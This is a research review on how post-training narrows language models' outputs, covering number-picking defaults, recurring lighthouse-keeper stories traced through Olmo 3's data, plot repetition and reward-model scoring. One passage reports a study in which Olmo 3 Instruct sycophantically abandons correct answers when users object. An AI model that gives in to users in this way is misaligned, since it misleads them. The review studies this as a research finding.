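In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's choices were less even than the base model's. Eight of the pairs are Qwen models that probably share much of their training, so this is weaker evidence than 15 unrelated cases would be, but the pattern also holds for all four of the other developers. Several base models were close to a fair draw. The OLMo-2-7B base model gave its most likely answer a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% in a fair draw. Learning to predict text therefore doesn't have to make a model nearly certain to pick one answer.

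The sampler can't explain the difference, since top-p sampling at temperature 1 added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

Tuning also made the models avoid the endpoints of the range more strongly. When picking a number from 1 to 30, the typical base model returned 1 or 30 about a third as often as an average number in between, while the typical tuned model returned them less than a ten-thousandth as often.

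Tuned models avoided round numbers much more than base models did. In the range up to 100, base models picked the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 at about 92% of their fair share, while tuned models almost never picked them. Tuned models also picked the other multiples of 5 at only 16% of their fair share, while base models picked them at slightly more than their fair share.

Ansari suspects that post-training data contain human habits of number choice, but writes that the data are not public for any of these models. OLMo 2's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has in fact published that model's post-training data, so researchers could search them for examples of people or models picking numbers.

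### A test of typicality bias

On its own, typicality bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which can't change the default. Yet the base and tuned defaults match in only three of the 15 pairs: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. In the base version of gemma-3-4b, the probability of answering 5 was 6.0%, and the probability of answering 17 was 3.1%. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power would have made 5 about 29 times as likely as 17, but the tuned model almost always answers 17.

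Many of these mismatches are weak evidence. The most likely answer from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 25, with a probability of only 4.5%, and the results of Samanta and colleagues suggest that a slightly different prompt might have put another number first.

The base models with a clear favourite provide a better test. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 17.8%, more than five times what a uniform choice would give. After tuning, 17 had 0.04% and 15 had 99.3%. By the ratio formula for reward training, the reward for 15 would have had to exceed the reward for 17 by at least 7.8 times the KL weight. Typicality bias can't have produced that gap, because it would have favoured 17. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 17 also fell, from 15.4% to 0.3%, but in Qwen3-8B it rose from 19.9% to 95.7%.

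The evidence from the avoided numbers is also mixed. Raising probabilities to a power could explain why the endpoints nearly disappeared, since a power of 8 turns a relative rate of 0.32 into about 0.0001. It couldn't explain why models stopped returning multiples of 10, which base models picked about as often as other numbers.

Typicality bias alone therefore can't explain most of these defaults, though it could have strengthened some of them. It could also matter more for stories than for numbers, because a story gives raters much more text that can seem familiar or unfamiliar.

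### The implicit reward for 17

The tuned version of gemma-3-4b gives 17 a probability of 99.96% when its reply already begins with "Answer: ". The base model gave 17 a probability of 3.06%. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the shift is

$$\log\frac{0.9996}{0.0004}-\log\frac{0.0306}{0.9694}\approx 7.8+3.5=11.3$$

If reward training with a KL penalty had produced this shift, and the other 29 numbers had all received the same reward, the reward for 17 would have been higher than theirs by 11.3 times the KL weight. With a KL weight of 0.1, the difference would be 1.1.

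This figure is quite sensitive to how the reply begins. When the reply doesn't already start with "Answer: ", the probability of 17 is 99.7%. A user wouldn't notice the difference, but the shift in log-odds falls to about 9.3 and the implied lead to 0.93.

More importantly, the calculation produces a reward even if training never used one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes post-training that includes distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger tuned model, and reinforcement learning, with rewards from human feedback, running code and checking maths answers. If the larger model already favoured 17, distillation could have passed on the preference without any reward for 17 in the small model's own training. The report's account of post-training doesn't give the KL weight either.

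Google DeepMind trained all the Gemma 3 models with distillation from the start, so a larger model's probabilities, as well as human text, shaped the base model's nearly even spread.

### Different prompts for base and tuned models

The implicit reward formula compares two models' answers to the same request, but the base and tuned models got different prompts. Base models often don't follow a bare instruction, so Ansari put two examples before the request, in which a request for a number from 1 to 7 got the answer 4 and one from 1 to 12 got 9. The tuned models got the request without examples, in a chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the assistant's reply.

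The template itself can make answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same nine tasks with and without it. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between two of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's endings, from 0.19 to 0.38. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the answers were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered sport, health and politics without it.

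Prompts with plain labels for the user and the assistant instead of the special markers also reduced variety, though less than the full template did.

Some of the gap between base and tuned models may therefore come from the chat template. Post-training would still be responsible, since it teaches a model what kind of reply should follow the template. But the tuned models might give more varied answers when the prompt looks less like a chat. Giving them the same two examples as the base models, with no template, would show how much of the gap remains.

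### One base model and four versions of tuning

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One version was Meta's own. The other three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open training recipe from Ai2 that applies SFT, then DPO, then a final round of reinforcement learning.

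Each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models picked 7 most often, but only by a little. All the tuned versions picked it much more often, and Meta's version picked it most of the time. By a chi-square measure, the tuned models' answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The SFT version of Tulu had moved least.

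Raising the temperature didn't undo the change. For each tuned 8B model, the researchers chose a temperature that made its next token at least as unpredictable as the base model's. The tuned model's picks were still spread less evenly across the numbers than the base model's. Much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When asked for ten numbers at once, the models spread their answers much more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But they did this by avoiding repeats, as people do, so an even spread can come from a predictable process. A fair source would produce ten different numbers from 0 to 10 only about once in 650 sequences, yet for every tuned model, a sequence without repeats was the most common result. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a fair source does.

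Predictability has a cost in games. The researchers had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities. It played the move that beat the model's most likely one, or searched its most likely hiding place. The scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
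|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column, although it was still far from random. In the Tulu rows, the stage that lowered scores most depended on the game. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered the score by 52 points at 8B and 45 at 70B, more than DPO did. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered it about twice as much as SFT. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference in most columns.

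A real opponent couldn't see the probabilities and would have to learn the model's habits. It might succeed, because the tuned models' moves followed a pattern, becoming more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

West and Potts also ran a small test of four-line poems, which suggests that preference data favor pleasantness over originality. The 70B base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. Raters' overall preferences had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If raters in preference tuning have similar tastes, they will push a model toward pleasant poems even when nobody wants less original ones.

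### Where the two studies disagree

For West and Potts, tuning strengthened a favourite that the base model already had. Ansari found that the base model's favourite was a poor guide to the tuned model's. The disagreement is mostly about larger ranges:

| Range | Most common default, base models | Most common default, tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (13 of 16) | 3 (30 of 33) |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (11 of 16) | 7 (28 of 33) |
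| 1 to 20 | 15 (5 of 16) | 14 (12 of 33) |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (6 of 16) | 17 (14 of 33) |
| 1 to 100 | 50 (4 of 16) | 42 (13 of 33) |

The tuned counts are higher because Ansari tested most tuned models with two prompt formats. For ranges up to 10, most base and tuned models favour the same number. For larger ranges, they favour different numbers. Even the agreement on 17 in the fourth row is misleading, because only two of the base models that favoured 17 still did after tuning.

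Tuning strengthened Llama 3.1 8B's preference for 7 in the range from 0 to 10. In the range from 1 to 30, Meta's tuning changed the model's favourite from 25 to 14.

One possible explanation is that a small range has a number that stands out in human writing, so the base model, the fine-tuning examples and the raters would all favour it. With 30 or 100 options, most base models have no strong favourite, so a few examples or an early lead in reinforcement learning could decide which number the tuned model favours. Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit this explanation, because it had a strong favourite before tuning but not the same one afterwards.

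The two studies also cover different models. All four of West and Potts's tuned versions start from the same model family, so the more frequent choice of 7 in each is closer to one observation than to four. Their 70B models were further from uniform than their 8B models in every version, including the base. Ansari tested nothing above 8B, so larger models could be even further from uniform than his table suggests.

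### The stage depends on the training data

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a later open model from Ai2, through every stage that Ai2 published. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average difference in meaning between two answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
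|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but with different data, and ended up with almost the same amount of variety. SFT caused nearly all the loss of variety in Think, while DPO also caused a lot of it in Instruct, so a researcher who studied only one version would misjudge DPO's effect on the other. DPO had little effect on Think, probably because SFT had already removed most of the variety.

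RL-Zero training may have changed the models very little, so the RL-Zero result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of narrower answers. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right on 56% of first attempts, the RL-Zero models on about 50% to 61%, and Think on 93%. Reinforcement learning can narrow answers considerably under the right conditions. On the same problems, the final stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

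Turning off Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate on harder tasks but left them about as similar to one another, so the loss of variety isn't just a result of reasoning before answering.

Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because a base model makes many different mistakes and removing them through training makes its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss of diversity remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors, but on a test of following instructions, 83% remained.

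Of their tasks, story writing comes closest to a choice where any answer would do. Think and Instruct each lost 63% of the base model's diversity on it, while the RL-Zero models lost almost none. A judge model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Developers may accept the loss of variety because the individual stories are better, even if readers end up with many similar ones.

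These figures measure how similar the answers were, but they don't show which answers became more common. Two versions of a model could give equally diverse answers even if their most common names or plots were completely different.

### Models that vary too much

Tuned models can also be more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues gave four of them up to 2,647 programming problems and collected 32 Python programs per problem from each. They compared the structural similarity of two programs by the same model with that of two programs by different people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as repetitive as people, and a lower ratio means it is more varied. The four median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models more repetitive than people and both Qwen models more varied.

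The comparison may exaggerate the Qwen models' variety. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Mistakes could have made the models' programs more varied, as they did for the Olmo base model. After fine-tuning on accepted human programs, all four models' scores moved closer to 1.

The same researchers found that a little fine-tuning can make a model more repetitive. Before tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's answers to social surveys were about as varied as people's. After training on a small set of human answers to one survey, it was 2.22 times as repetitive as people. With more than about 3,000 examples, its repetitiveness returned to within 10% of the human level.

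They also prove a limit on how wrong a model's variety can be. Let $C(p)$ be the probability that two people give the same answer, and $C(q)$ the same probability for the model. Then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where the right-hand side measures how far the model's distribution $q$ is from the human one, $p$. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold. A model can match people's level of variety and still have different favourites.

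Comparing models with people instead of with an even draw also changes the verdict on numbers. In YouGov's survey, 33% of Britons picked 7 from 1 to 10, which by itself puts them at least 0.23 from an even draw. The median base model in Ansari's test was 0.19 away, so base models may be slightly more even than people. The median tuned model was 0.74 away, which is much too uneven by either standard.

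### A default blamed on the wrong method

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early and influential report of this narrowing, but it was wrong about the cause. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on any other number, and its ranking of the other numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, much as in Ansari's pairs.

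The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". The author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated answers. In the correction, the author wrote that RLHF had seemed a satisfying explanation because reinforcement learning is known to reduce variety. Dozens of people had discussed the model's behaviour with the author over several months, and none had challenged the assumption.

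The comparison probably also used the wrong base model. A footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* suggests that text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci. The number choices of code-davinci-002 were about as even as davinci's, so this mistake mattered less.

In March 2023, a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't settle on 97. Across several prompts, the base model wasn't consistently more varied than the two tuned ones. The follow-up suggests that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, may preserve some variety.

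That evidence doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause either. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was far more repetitive than text-davinci-002 when writing poems. Measuring uncertainty one token at a time can miss such repetition, because a model can vary its wording and still always arrive at the same content. *Mysteries of mode collapse* relays Paul Christiano's account of a model that researchers at OpenAI, where he worked at the time, accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story it was asked to continue, the model ended up describing a wedding party. In that case the researchers knew what the reward was, so they could connect the default to its cause.

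It is still unclear where text-davinci-002's preference for 97 came from. The highly rated answers used to train it may have come from earlier models that had been through RLHF. If so, fine-tuning could have copied a preference that RLHF had created in those models. Text-davinci-003 does not share the preference, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since the two models may have learned from different answers. Checking would require the fine-tuning examples, which OpenAI has not published.

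## Tracing a default story to the training data

When a developer publishes its training data, as Ai2 has done for Olmo 3, researchers can search the data for the source of a default. Hamilton and Mimno did this for lighthouse stories in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the smaller version of Olmo 3 Think. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the 20,000 stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

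To get a fixed list of search terms, the researchers had another model extract the first names, settings and jobs from every story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models had used, then applied a statistical cut-off to find the most common. This left eleven core words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the jobs keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. That figure slightly overstates how alike the stories are, because a baker or a mayor could appear in almost any fiction. But 66.6% contain "lighthouse", "Elias" or "keeper".

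### From novels to post-training examples

To test whether the models were copying published fiction, Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021. "Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels (2,428 versus 2.7 times per million words). Amateur fiction didn't match the models' stories either. Of 272,600 stories that people had posted in a Reddit writing forum, 235 (less than 0.1%) mention a lighthouse.

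Neither collection is a perfect baseline, because the Reddit writers were responding to specific prompts and the novelists chose their own subjects. The study included no stories from people who were told simply to write one. Such people might also favor a few subjects, as people favor a few numbers when asked to pick one, though it is hard to believe that half would write about a lighthouse.

The researchers then trained a classifier to pick out fiction from the web text in Olmo 3's training data. In that fiction, "Elias" appeared 4.0 times per million words. The classifier also identified 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and in those "Elias" appeared 52.7 times per million words. Some of these texts may not be stories, because about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction in a test were not fiction.

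The 2,428 figure pools four models, and only Olmo's data are open. It is fairer to compare Olmo's data with the stories that Olmo itself wrote. All rates are per million words:

| Word | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo's own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
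| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The three names rank in the same order by frequency in the post-training stories as in Olmo's own. Raising their post-training rates to a power of about 2.7 roughly reproduces the ratios between them in Olmo's stories. Training could therefore have amplified a preference already in the examples, though three names are too few to establish this.

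The lighthouse is harder to explain. The word "lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, but Olmo uses it almost 200 times as often as the post-training stories do. Amplification alone also can't explain why Olmo writes "keeper" more than twice as often as "mayor", because "mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training stories.

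### Which stage has the examples

Hamilton and Mimno also counted the stories with at least one core word at each stage of post-training:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

These counts add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the total of 3,053 the researchers report. They stress the contribution of the later stages because the share rises from stage to stage. But SFT still has about 70% of the examples, and the counts don't show that a story in a later stage has more influence than one in SFT.

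The figure for reinforcement learning is especially weak evidence. The counts by source suggest that about 337 of the 370 core stories in that stage's data come from one set of exercises in following several instructions at once. In the rest of the data, the share is 1.9%, lower than in SFT. Also, according to Ai2's report *Olmo 3* (2025), the data for this stage supply prompts for the model to answer, not stories to imitate.

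For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If "Elias" were just as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to encourage the name. Ai2 published both answers, so anyone could easily count the rejected ones too.

### Why so few stories could set the default

Only 3.8% of the post-training stories contain a core word, and many of those may count only because they include an ordinary word such as "mayor". Yet the pattern dominates what the models write. Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the story data is fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and some of it is sexual. A model that learned to avoid this material might fall back on a harmless story about a lighthouse keeper. Consistent with this idea, the source with the highest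 share of core stories is a safety dataset, at 22.8%, although that is only about 23 stories out of 101.

However, a model that avoided unsafe stories would have to disregard about 96% of the post-training stories for core stories to make up 88.3% of the rest, even if it kept every core story. The safe stories are unlikely to be that uniform, since core stories don't dominate any of the ten topics into which the researchers sorted the collection.

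It is also unclear how preference tuning would have favoured safe stories in Olmo's case. No rater chose the preferred answers in Olmo 3 Think's DPO data. Ai2 had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write all the preferred answers and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write all the rejected ones. DPO could still have favoured lighthouses if they were more common in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones. If so, Olmo's habit should become much stronger at the DPO stage.

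Another possibility is that Olmo copied the story from other models. Hardly any human fiction in the study contains the name Elara, but it is fairly common in the post-training stories, many of them written by models. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 used DeepSeek-R1 to write the SFT answers to ordinary chat requests, including users' requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Olmo therefore didn't learn these stories from ChatGPT's replies, although Gizmodo mentions WildChat as a possible shared source of the pattern.

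Some informal evidence suggests that DeepSeek's models have the habit. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May asked several chatbots, including DeepSeek, for a story and often got lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. If Olmo copied its default story from DeepSeek-R1, then DeepSeek-R1 should give similar stories to the same bare requests, and the lighthouse should appear in Olmo's stories straight after SFT. Copying would not explain how DeepSeek-R1 acquired the habit.

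Copying alone also doesn't explain the jump from 3.0% of the SFT stories to most of the output, but the wording of the request might. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story probably say what it should be about, so few training prompts resemble "Write a story". Suppose 400 of the 78,958 stories answered such a bare request, and 350 of those had a core word. Those 350 would add less than half a percentage point to the overall share, but a model that learned from the 400 would use a core word in about 88% of its responses to bare requests.

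Researchers could test this without training anything, by sorting the stories by how specific their prompts are. The core share should be high for vague prompts and low for specific ones. Some evidence already contradicts the strictest version of the idea. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts, and Elara was the most common name in the Málaga researchers' English stories, which had to include five given items.

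I find copying combined with bare requests the most plausible of these accounts for Olmo, but nobody has yet shown that it is right.

### What one open model can't settle

There is little evidence for the claim in the study's abstract that the core words are found in preference data "likely to have been used by all current models". Most of the examples are in SFT data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published theirs. The four models also tend to use different names. "Elias" appears mainly in Gemini's stories (10,752 times per million words) and "Mara" in GPT's (10,718), while Olmo more often uses "Elara". Claude rarely uses any of the three, though it writes "lighthouse" more than any other model. If all four had learned the story from the same examples, they would probably share the names as well as the lighthouse.

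Even for Olmo, the search found only where the words occur, and a model can learn a habit from examples that don't visibly contain it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users objected to a correct answer, Olmo 3 Instruct abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yet the researchers found only 11 preference pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and none of the preferred answers gave in wrongly.

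The cause was which models wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gives in to users far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO training passed on this difference even though the answers were about other things. Training only on pairs from these two models produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most suspicious made little difference.

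Olmo 3 Think's preference data come from the same two Qwen models. A tendency to write about lighthouses could therefore have spread through stories that never mention one, in which case counting words would miss the cause. A name may be less likely to spread this way than a general tendency to agree, but because it is possible, deleting the 3,053 core stories and retraining would not be a sufficient test.

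### The retraining experiment

The first step needs no training. Ai2 has published Olmo 3 Think after each stage, so researchers could request a few thousand stories from each version and see when the lighthouse appears. They could then change one part of the data at a time and retrain:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Make core words equally common in preferred and rejected stories | Preference tuning favours these stories | The default becomes much weaker |
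| Have a different model write the SFT stories | Olmo copied another model | Olmo adopts the new model's favourites |
| Replace the names and settings only in answers to bare requests | A few similar prompts set the default | Olmo adopts the replacements |

Replacing words is a better test than deleting stories. If the researchers replaced "lighthouse" with "windmill" in a few hundred examples and Olmo began writing about windmills, they would know that those examples mattered. They would also need to repeat the original training with different random seeds, because a default could change by chance.

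The experiment is feasible. *WildTrace* (2026), which evaluates methods of detecting training data, reran the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version on Ai2's open data, using eight GPUs for the DPO run. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new DPO versions for one experiment. Think would take more compute to retrain because its examples include long written reasoning.

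### Do the plots repeat too?

*Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) quotes Hamilton as saying of models' stories, "They all tend to write the exact same one." Counting words can't establish that, because two stories about a lighthouse keeper may have different plots, and the same plot may be told in entirely different words.

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) looked for repeated events instead. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 endings. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's endings resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark.

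To measure such repetition, the researchers cut a story off at various points and had a model write many new continuations from each. GPT-4 then judged how often a given event $i$ from the original story appeared in them. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from point $j$ that contain the event, its uniqueness score is

$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j<i}\lambda^j\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j<i}\lambda^j}$$

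where $\lambda$ is less than 1, so repetitions count for more when the model has seen less of the story. An event that appears in half of the continuations from every point scores 0.69, and rarer events score higher. Across 100 stories, events in the stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often recurred, sometimes in the other model's continuations, while those in human stories rarely did.

This comparison favours the human writers because the score measures how likely a model is to produce an event. A plot twist that thousands of people have used would still score as original if models avoided it.

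D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, avoided this problem by comparing stories with one another. They took 44 prompts from the Reddit forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. In each comparison, a judge decided which of two stories had a plot closer to a third. When one of the two came from the same source as the third, the judge chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models, compared with 30.8% for human stories. The main judge was an automated method that agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

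The two human stories came from different people, but each pair of model stories came from one model. One person answering the same prompt twice might also repeat a plot. The comparison is still the right one for readers, who would get stories from many authors if they weren't getting them from a model.

These prompts were specific, so the effect of bare requests can't be the only reason models' stories are alike. It could explain why the lighthouse appears when the user gives no subject, while something broader in training may limit the range of plots. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind that also found that models' stories tend to have tidy, single-threaded plots.

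D K and Hatzel showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the results were still much closer to one another than to human stories. Raising the temperature made the plots noticeably more varied only for the SFT version of Olmo 3 Instruct. That version also repeated its own plots less than any other model, at 62.6%, and the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning repeated theirs more. The researchers left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories.

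Preference tuning therefore seems to have made Instruct's plots more alike. The lighthouse stories, however, came from Think, which had already lost most of its variety at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety in the stories' wording, which rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model. A reader who looked only at the phrasing would have thought the stories had become more diverse.

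## Asking reward models directly

Researchers can measure how much reward a model would earn for a possible answer by entering the request and the answer into an open reward model and reading the score. Training data show only which examples the model learned from. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question has many reasonable answers, such as love, freedom and music, but it asks for an opinion, unlike "pick a number."

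### Scoring a whole vocabulary

A reward model scores one reply at a time, so the researchers had to run it once for each token, which is about 256,000 times for a model with Gemma's vocabulary and 128,000 for one with Llama 3's. Most tokens are not sensible answers, since the vocabularies also contain word fragments, computer code and emoji. But the ranking is complete and has no sampling error, and nobody has to guess in advance which answers might score well.

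They chose ten models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The table gives each model's three highest-scoring words, ignoring capitals and spaces:

| Reward model | Base model | Top three words |
|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | love, joy, potential |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | love, life, joy |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | love, joy, happiness |
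| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | love, felicity, sonder |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | life, love, disputed |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | love, life, happiness |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | love, life, happiness |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | love, subjective, life |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | freedom, love, life |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | love, happiness, life |

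Eight of the ten models put "love" first. GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B ranked words differently, although the same developer trained both on the same preference data. After "freedom", "love" and "life", the Llama-based model favoured words such as "imagination" and "opportunity". The Gemma-based model favoured "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

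Equally acceptable answers can receive very different rewards. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "Freedom" 3.27 and "Peace" 2.16. With a KL weight of 0.1, the ratio formula for reward training turns that difference of 1.11 into a multiplier of about 66,000. Capitalization also affected the reward, with the same model scoring "LOVE" almost a full point above "love". That gap is about nine times the lead of "freedom" over "LOVE".

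A high score still doesn't make an answer likely, because the trained model's choice also depends on the starting model. With both words in lower case, GRM-Gemma2-2B scored "felicity" 0.125 above "love", which at the same KL weight would multiply the odds of "felicity" over "love" by 3.5. If the starting model was 1,000 times as likely to write "love", the trained model would still be about 290 times as likely to write it.

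### How far the models disagree

To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million such choices among more than 7,000 items. The researchers had each reward model score the same items as candidates for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

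On average, two reward models ranked a pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model agreed with the website's ranking about 65% of the time. Random orderings would agree 50% of the time. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures of the items, so some of the gap between models and people is expected. The disagreement among reward models is more surprising, because developers train them for much the same purpose and often treat them as interchangeable.

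By itself, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When the researchers also included leaderboard position, it explained far more, and the base model added only a little. The two effects are hard to separate with ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the leaderboard's top five, while all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th.

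### Frequent words and reversed questions

Reward models are supposed to judge how good an answer is, regardless of how common it is in ordinary text. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with word frequencies in British English and found that common words tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically significant in eight of the ten models when they asked for the "greatest" thing, in all ten for "best", and in seven for "worst".

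Pleasant words are also more common in English, which could explain part of the effect. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The evidence is therefore mixed for the two positive questions but fairly strong for "worst".

This is close to what typicality bias predicts, but it doesn't show that the raters preferred common words. The researchers suspect that the reward models got some of this preference from the language models they were built from.

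The scores also depend on the question. Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference, while changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words. But many tokens scored badly on both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "impossible" and the noncommittal "depends".

### Low scores for names of groups

Some of the lowest-scoring words named groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token in GRM-Llama3.2-3B. "Blacks" was near the bottom in GRM-Gemma2-2B, among slurs and words for violent crimes.

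The name of a group is an odd answer to this question, so some penalty would be reasonable. The EloEverything comparison is better evidence of a problem, because people and models ranked the same items. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest and the worst thing. A low score for "worst" would be welcome by itself, but the two results together suggest that mentioning the group lowers the score whatever the question.

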